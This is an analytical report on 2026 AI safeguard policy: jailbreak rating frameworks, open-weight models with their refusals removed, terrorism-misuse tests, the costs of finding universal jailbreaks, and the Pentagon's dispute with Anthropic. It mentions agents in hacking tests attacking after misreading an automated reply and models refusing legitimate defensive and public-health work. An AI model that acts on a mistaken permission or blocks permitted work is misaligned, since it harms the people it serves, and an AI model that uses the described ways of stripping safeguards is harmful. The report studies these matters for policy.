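On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with the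 government.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme, so it probably did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out. Even so, Fox Business' sources say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case. Anthropic says that before launch it worked with the government, AISI and others on thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards.

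The letter of 12 June relied on export-control powers that the order neither created nor removed. Kessler testified that such a letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. A developer can still decline to take part, but it now has to consider that the government might restrict its model after release. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

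Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to every company. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. Anthropic wants any power to block releases written into law, with a clear and fair procedure. In the meantime, it has promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

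CNAS proposed an option between a private letter and a new law. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity, from a repair to cutting off public access. CNAS also proposed scoring how long a task a jailbreak can sustain, from a single answer to extended work by an agent, which Anthropic's four criteria do not measure directly. Under this plan, a public body would have made the comparison with other companies' models that Anthropic made itself.

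### The severity framework since July

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as a counterpart for AI. Techzine was warier and saw Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware (*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*) found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The framework keeps essentially the same four criteria, scores each from zero to three, and groups them into severity and likelihood. On capability gain, which still outweighs the rest, a zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing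 tools, and a three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The two accounts of the Amazon finding would put it at opposite ends of that scale.

Developers should still deal with a jailbreak rated zero, but under their ordinary policies. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

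## Open-weight models and dangerous help available elsewhere

Anthropic could obey the government's letter in June because Fable 5 ran only on computers that the company or its business partners controlled. Nobody could do the same for an open-weight model, because anyone may already have a copy. Open-weight models are also the basis of critics' most common objection to safeguards, that a refusal achieves little if the user can ask another model.

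### What a developer gives up with the weights

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay by a writer who generally favours open models, explains why refusal training, classifiers and account bans all fail once a model's weights are released. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see what they do with it. The developer can't ban them either, because it doesn't know who they are.

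The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take it back. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on. By contrast, after researchers found a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that covered every user at once.

An altered model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that altered versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release, a figure from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. The maker of one program for altering models says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a republished Financial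 Times report.

The most important safeguard for an open-weight model is therefore deciding whether to publish it. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its models' abilities before release and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. Google called the removal of safeguards a known problem for all open models and said it tests its own rigorously before launch.

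Unlike the other technical safeguards, training-data filtering has an effect that stays in the weights. OpenAI used it for its open-weight models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons reduced harmful answers. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago is less sure. He told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material may fail to detect malicious use. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes weaknesses in even the best protections now available for open-weight models.

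### Thousands of altered copies

WXXI News reports that Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download, lists over 6,000 models altered by the most common method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories, or storage pages, on the site in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or free of safeguards. That count isn't limited to one method, and several repositories can hold copies of the same model.

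The program's maker told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own counts, and they don't show how many people use altered models. One person or automated system can download a model many times.

Many of these users have no violent purpose. WXXI News mentions security researchers, people who make pornography, and police who might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. A tenfold rise in the number of altered models also doesn't mean a tenfold rise in danger. An attacker needs only one, so the ability of the best altered model they can find and run matters more than the number available.

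### What altered models will answer

Tech Against Terrorism has run its safety test twice, first as a pilot in July and then as a larger edition in October. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the pilot, and several news organisations covered the October edition.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 162 tested, 134 ranked |
| Requests | Almost 2,500 across all models | 627 different requests |
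| Overall result | About a third of responses gave usable help | 81 of the 134 ranked models gave a complete answer |
| Altered models | Two, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests | All 13 failed |

CBS News reports that three in five models failed in October, while The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all but two gave useful information. The two accounts are consistent because 51 models gave useful advice without a complete answer. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* identifies the two models that passed as Anthropic's.

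Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, gives the clearest measure of what removing safeguards does. It scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards intact and about 3 after someone removed them. In October, unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so the difference came from changes people made to the models after release.

These scores measure how willing a model is to answer. CBS News notes that the test does not establish whether a person could act on the model's answers. A small model from 2024 could confidently give bad advice and still score close to zero. Even the much stronger models in the Active Site trial did not measurably raise beginners' success on the trial's main outcome, so an altered copy of a weak model is unlikely to enable a beginner to make a weapon. The same loss of safeguards would matter far more in a much stronger model.

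The tests also show that refusals can be shallow. In October, models gave a usable response in just under 2 per cent of cases when the user declared a terrorist purpose, but almost nine times as often when the user gave a respectable reason for the same kind of request. Adam Hadley, the group's founder, said of a model that behaves this way, "It has been made polite." Few terrorists would announce themselves, so the lower figure is a poor guide to real attempts.

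### Little sign of terrorist use so far

Tech Against Terrorism found almost no evidence that terrorists use altered models. CBS News reports one exception, an extremist chatbot. According to LBC, a self-described Nazi had removed a model's safeguards, given it a persona and charged $14.88, a number with special meaning for neo-Nazis.

The finding presumably concerns altered models rather than AI in general. In July the group's own tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had given practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and linked them to more than 70 deaths. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said Boko Haram had used the major companies' ordinary systems since 2023, including to study failed attacks and improve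 its security. The interviewer writes that such cases have not reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

Terrorists may have had little reason to look for altered models while ordinary ones answered them. In November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. As the companies improve their safeguards, some terrorists may move to altered models. Someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer, so the police might learn of it only after an arrest. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that terrorists aren't using altered models.

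In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) take a more sceptical view. They argue that many of the feared threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Altered models meet most of these criteria, since they are often free and anyone can download them. They are weakest on reliability, and an error in dangerous work could kill the person relying on the model.

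### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, does this for a terrorist attack carried out with AI. It examines how specific mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

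Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained the main ideas in the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The group counts an event as major if it passes the casualty or damage threshold in AI laws such as California's. It expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that developers and government testers already watch most closely, and the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

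Casper's reason is that a closed model can have several layers of protection, and a developer that uses all of them can make sustained misuse very difficult, though not impossible. Open-weight models are hard to protect, and some closed-model developers don't use the layers they have.

Anyone can check the prediction if an attack happens and investigators identify the model. The prediction is fairly safe, though, because it rules out only well-protected closed models. It also concerns what kind of model an attacker would use, so it could be right even if the chance of an attack is very small. Known terrorist use so far has mostly involved the big companies' ordinary systems, but those cases fell short of the paper's thresholds, and models from 2023 to 2025 were less protected than the best models are now.

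### How far behind open models are

The objection that the same abilities are available elsewhere is strongest when other models are as capable as the restricted one. According to WXXI News, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The Financial Times reports that open models have historically narrowed the gap within six to twelve months.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before the company published its weights. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. In an earlier AISI test, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps on a simulated attack that also had 32 steps. If the two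 results are comparable, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this kind of task, but far behind the best models available in July.

If open models follow closed ones within a year, then by the summer of 2026 the public could download rough equals of Claude Opus 4 and the other 2025 models that first needed biological safeguards, and remove their refusals. Those 2025 models may not have had the dangerous ability, and the general lag may not hold for biology, especially where a developer has filtered the training data. Even so, safeguards on closed models of that level may no longer add much protection.

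Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by the same reasoning an open-weight equivalent would appear between autumn 2026 and spring 2027.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and the altered models that run on a laptop are smaller and weaker. A funded group could rent the necessary machines, and an unscrupulous hosting company could offer an altered version of K3 to anyone with an account. For now, hardware requirements keep some lone individuals from using the strongest open models, but they wouldn't stop a state or a successful criminal group.

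### Shopping around among closed models

A person refused by one model can try another company's flagship model instead of an open-weight one. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compared four companies' flagship models and found very large differences in how well their safeguards held up. In tests in July 2026, a random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the numbers rose to 385 and 231. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

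The researchers estimated that it cost about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the four models, the cost varied by more than a hundredfold. They warn that terrorists refused by one model could "shop around" for another that will help. An attacker who gave up on Fable 5 could therefore look for help elsewhere at little cost.

This supports the objection only in part. FAR.AI tested whether a model would help, not whether its help was as good as Fable 5's. As in the worked example with a rival model, a weaker alternative removes only part of the safeguards' benefit. The results also differed by subject. For biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5, although it had found ten in the previous version, Grok 4.3.

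An attacker who tries several closed models gives each company a chance to notice. Some people will give up after the first refusal, and others may not know which model is easiest to trick. These effects are hard to measure, but they mean that a refusal still has some value when alternatives are available.

FAR.AI's researchers also say that developers could prevent the failures they found with publicly described methods that other companies already use. When the weak alternative is another closed model, its developer can fix the weakness, so the availability of the same help elsewhere is a reason to raise that company's standard.

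### Rival developers and the pledge to pause

Developers' own policies take account of the objection that dangerous help is available elsewhere. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protection, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a case to the US government for regulation.

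OpenAI's similar clause requires it to stay more protective than a rival whose actions lead it to relax its rules, but safeguards could still weaken gradually. If that rival then relaxes its own rules in response, OpenAI could loosen its rules again and still be the more protective of the two, with each step adding only a little risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, identifies this danger in several of the twelve policies it reviews. It warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let companies weaken their standards together over time. It also finds that some companies had already weakened commitments without a clear justification. The companies' scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, on a scale based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

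In February 2026, Anthropic, the highest scorer, gave up its pledge to pause, and it no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose influence over how the technology develops.

That argument is reasonable when a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since a pause would do little to keep the ability from attackers. It is much weaker for a developer that is ahead, because its next model would create an ability not yet available elsewhere. The new policy still treats that case differently, but Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and a lead can shrink within weeks, as AISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.5 showed.

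If every leading company reasons this way, none of them pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause to a race. Only an agreement or law that binds its competitors would change a company's decision. As a result, Anthropic's strictest standards, which it recommends for the whole industry, apply only if its competitors accept them too.

The objection also doesn't apply to a pause meant to prevent accidents. An attacker refused by one company may find another, but if a company stops its agents from breaking into a stranger's servers, a rival's agents won't do it instead. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models in September because of safety concerns, according to the Harvard Gazette. That pause reduced the danger from OpenAI's own agents, whatever models its competitors were offering.

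### The months that a restriction buys

Supporters of restrictions reply that delay is valuable even if every ability eventually becomes public. In an invented example, a new model lets attackers carry out 100 serious break-ins a month, and defenders need eight months to repair enough flaws to halve that number. If an open-weight equivalent comes out immediately, attackers average about 75 break-ins a month during the repairs, or 600 in total. If it comes out eight months later and defenders have finished their repairs, attackers manage 50 a month, or 400 over the first eight months after release.

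The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If they start only when the open model is released, the delay just postpones the 600 break-ins that attackers carry out over the next eight months. Trusted access lets defenders start early. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, but governments can use a delay to tighten the screening of DNA orders.

Some people expect closed models to stay far enough ahead to protect everyone. The February essay quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*. He thought that in 2028 a small developer might release an open-weight equivalent of a February 2027 model. By then, he wrote, far stronger AI systems with access to intelligence data would probably detect any terrorist group that used it to build a biological weapon, though he was not confident of this.

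The essay objects that this would require surveillance of people who use open models around the world, which no country could impose alone and few AI leaders want. The first signs of danger have also appeared before any such system exists. This objection is convincing for the next few years. A more modest version of Kokotajlo's argument may hold, in which stronger closed models find and fix software flaws faster than weaker open ones can exploit them. That would protect against hacking much more than against biological weapons.

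### Why many people still want open models

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good example of when open models are useful. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that it used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the attack because advanced closed models had refused. The closed models had misclassified the investigators' work as an attempt to exploit the systems, and Hugging Face had no time to apply for special access while it was under attack.

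Outside researchers can also examine open models directly, while users of closed models see only what the company allows. Companies and public bodies such as hospitals can adapt open models and run them on their own machines. According to the February essay, open models are one of the few checks on the power of the largest AI companies. The maker of the altering program went further, telling NPR in a report carried by WXXI News that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

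Most of these benefits come from ordinary abilities, such as programming, translation and analysing records, while the most serious dangers come from a few subjects. A developer can publish a model with those abilities and still filter out some of the dangerous knowledge. Filtering is difficult for hacking, because the knowledge that helped Hugging Face's investigators would also help an attacker.

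Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test, before release, how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, publish the result, and hold back a model that fails a common safety test. It also wants hosting sites to keep altered models that fail an independent test out of search results and app stores, and to check the identity of people who download them. It does not want to ban open models.

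Jernite welcomed the test as one signal among many, but said some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider system less safe. He also objected to treating altered models as harmful, because refusals can block useful work as well as dangerous work. Identity checks would deter casual users and give the police a record, and they would hardly affect legitimate researchers who don't mind giving their names. The checks would not stop a determined attacker, who could get a copy of the model from another site or from someone who had already downloaded it.

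## The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on Claude

Identity checks do little to resolve disagreements over how the US military may use a model. Anthropic knew who in the military was using Claude, and the military had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. They still fell out in early 2026 over the wording of a contract. The Pentagon, the headquarters of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

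Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her ruling on one of the lawsuits that followed, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the public version. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out the two disputed uses.

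These limits were purely contractual. Once the military had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see what the military asked it, change the model or switch it off. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also built safeguards against the two uses into its models. Both accounts may be right, since training can make a model more likely to refuse a request, but Anthropic could not have intervened if the model had complied.

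### Why Anthropic kept two limits

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each limit. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance concerns deliberate use. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but a powerful model could combine them into a picture of any person's life, for millions of people. Amodei thinks this is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

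He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's models would make too many mistakes. He supports the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thinks fully autonomous ones may one day be critical to national defence. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

Better models would therefore weaken the case for the limit on weapons but strengthen the case for the limit on surveillance, because a more reliable model is safer in a weapon and better at surveillance. The concerns about accidents and deliberate misuse do overlap, though. Anthropic also worried that Claude might accidentally collect more information about Americans than its user intended. And in a January essay, Amodei called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which would be deliberate misuse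 by a government.

### From the January memo to the blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), which gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

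Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

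Anthropic refused on 26 February, the same week it gave up its pledge to pause. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

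The formal label came in a letter dated 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

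The Pentagon objected to a company setting the limit. Congress makes the law, commanders decide how to fight within it, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of both, but nobody elects a software supplier. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander using five companies' products would have to follow five sets. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

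The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's approach would not work in practice. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander facing an incoming missile cannot wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and the remark seems to have come from an offer to be flexible. But the problem is real, because somebody has to interpret a limit in unclear cases. Read literally, Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon covers a defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot.

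A third argument was that Claude might fail the military during an operation, and that people might die as a result. The evidence for this is thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions two incidents the government relied on:

- Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.
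- Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin's order describes only an unnamed executive's question to a contractor, and records that Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection.

Michael's original memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later dropped the claim that the company could tamper with an installed model.

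In November Michael gave a reason that goes well beyond the two limits Lin describes as still in dispute. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to the companies that build the Pentagon's weapons.

The Pentagon's best argument is the one about accountability. It justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin and Amodei both accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not justify punishing Anthropic. The argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Parnell calls mass surveillance illegal, but Amodei objects partly to legal practices, such as analysing purchased data. A contract that allows any lawful use would allow those practices.

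### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The two courts later reached opposite results:

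| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Exclusion unlawful and blocked | Exclusion stands |

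Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court applied a broader statute than Lin did, without rejecting her reading of hers, and concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterwards. The court also thought Anthropic could influence Claude through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The point about updates looks weak, because on the undisputed facts in Lin's case Anthropic can only supply a replacement model, which the Pentagon tests before using it.

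Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon, but the government's argument, like Anthropic's, relied on the model being unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Anthropic thought an unpredictable model should not fire weapons on its own, while the government thought one from this supplier should not be in its systems at all. The government conceded in Lin's court, however, that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, and its replacements for Claude are also black boxes.

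The exclusion has led to a rapid move to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

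### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised the same concerns. Google's Gemini models were already on GenAI.mil, which launched with them in December 2025 for tasks such as writing documents, according to Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that by late February xAI had signed an agreement and Google was close to a further deal. Annett and Giordano describe a plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

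OpenAI announced its deal, which reportedly included a "safety layer", within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Hegseth had set a deadline of early July for every new AI contract to allow any lawful use, so all three companies have presumably accepted that term. It is less clear whether other clauses narrow it.

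*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies, including Anthropic. More than 100 Google employees asked their company in February for limits similar to Anthropic's, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal can achieve less, even against accidents, because the Pentagon can put a rival's model into the same weapon. The refusal would then prevent accidents only if the replacement were more reliable than Claude, and would make them more likely if it were less reliable.

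### Which harms would be catastrophic

Mass surveillance could do enormous damage without killing anyone, by frightening people out of protesting, exposing journalists' sources and helping a government stay in power. This damage would fall outside the numerical definitions of catastrophe, though it might fit the World Internet Conference's looser wording. The case for the surveillance limit rests on civil liberties, so it holds whether or not the damage counts as catastrophic.

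The harm from mistakes by autonomous weapons varies much more. A drone that fires on its own side might kill a few soldiers, and one that misses its target might lead to a lost battle. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A similar mistake by a machine would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths in California's law but not the thousands in OpenAI's framework. A war between major powers would exceed every threshold. California's law also excludes lawful federal activity, so a lawful military operation might not count under it however many people died.

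### From a mistaken shot to a war

The airliner case shows that people make such mistakes too, and that these need not lead to all-out war. A mistake escalates only if the other side misreads it and responds before anyone can correct it. Suppose a system guarding a warship mistakes a rival navy's patrol boat for an attacker and sinks it. The rival's commanders cannot tell whether this was an error or an order, and any automatic defences they have may fire within seconds. Each government then has casualties to answer for, and blaming a software fault sounds like an excuse.

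A hypothetical example shows how much a human reviewer can reduce the risk of a wider war. Suppose a system makes 10,000 targeting decisions in a campaign and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and so launches ten mistaken attacks. If each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a wider war, the overall chance is a little under 10 per cent. A careful reviewer who catches nine errors out of ten cuts it to about 1 per cent. A tired or hurried reviewer who catches only one in ten leaves it above 8 per cent. Parnell's assurance that people will stay involved is therefore worth most if they have the time and information to disagree with the system.

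The danger would be greater if many copies of one model made the same error at the same time, because ten boats sunk in an hour would look like a planned attack.

The best recent evidence on reliability comes from the hacking tests of 2026, in which Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission to attack. Either error would be alarming in a weapon. But the tests did not involve identifying targets and ran with some safeguards off, so they can't provide an error rate for a weapon. Amodei's statement gives neither an error rate nor the level of reliability a weapon would need.

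The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it. In his memo, Hegseth calls for vendors' latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. A month may be long enough to find common faults, but a fault that appears only in rare battlefield conditions could easily go unnoticed.

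## What restrictions cost and when they can be relaxed

The Pentagon could punish a supplier whose limits it disliked, but most people who run into a safeguard have no such leverage. They include security staff investigating a break-in, virologists, and programmers who build AI models. Some of them do work that prevents catastrophes, so safeguards that slow them down more than attackers can add to the risk.

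An invented example shows when safeguards would do more harm than good. Suppose 100 attackers a year each try once to break into a hospital, and 20 succeed when both sides have unrestricted models. Safeguards discourage some attackers, but they also hamper the hospitals' security staff, so one attempt in four now succeeds. If safeguards discourage 40 attackers, there are 15 break-ins. If they discourage only 10, there are 22 or 23, which is worse than having no safeguards. Safeguards reduce break-ins only if they discourage more than 20 attackers. Nobody has measured how many attackers real safeguards discourage or how much they hamper defenders.

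### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, and 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 999,990 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,000,940 |

Only about 1 in 1,050 blocked requests is harmful, even though the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to about 1 in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to about 1 in 106.

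The classifier can still be worth using despite these figures. If each wrongly blocked user loses five minutes, catching one harmful request uses about 88 hours of other people's time. That is a small loss if the request would have brought someone closer to starting an epidemic, but a large one if the person could have found the same answer with a search engine.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose that 4 million of the requests concern biology or security, and that all the false alarms are among them. The classifier then blocks one in four of those requests, while most users never notice it.

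Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) began to measure this in biology in *BioTIER*, which put 542 expert-written questions to 52 models. They wanted models to refuse 398 of the questions when ordinary users asked them, and to answer the other 144, which were harmless, though some were about risky subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the first group and 23.7 per cent of the harmless questions, the highest share in both cases. Most models refused fewer than 2 per cent of the harmless questions. The harmless questions that the strictest models refused were mostly close to dangerous topics.

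These figures understate how much restrictions hinder some users. Marshall and colleagues think verified researchers should be able to ask 149 of the 398 questions, so a virologist would also count refusing any of those as a mistake.

A model can refuse more risky questions without refusing more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the risky questions in May and 73.5 per cent on 2 July, with almost no change in its answers to the harmless ones.

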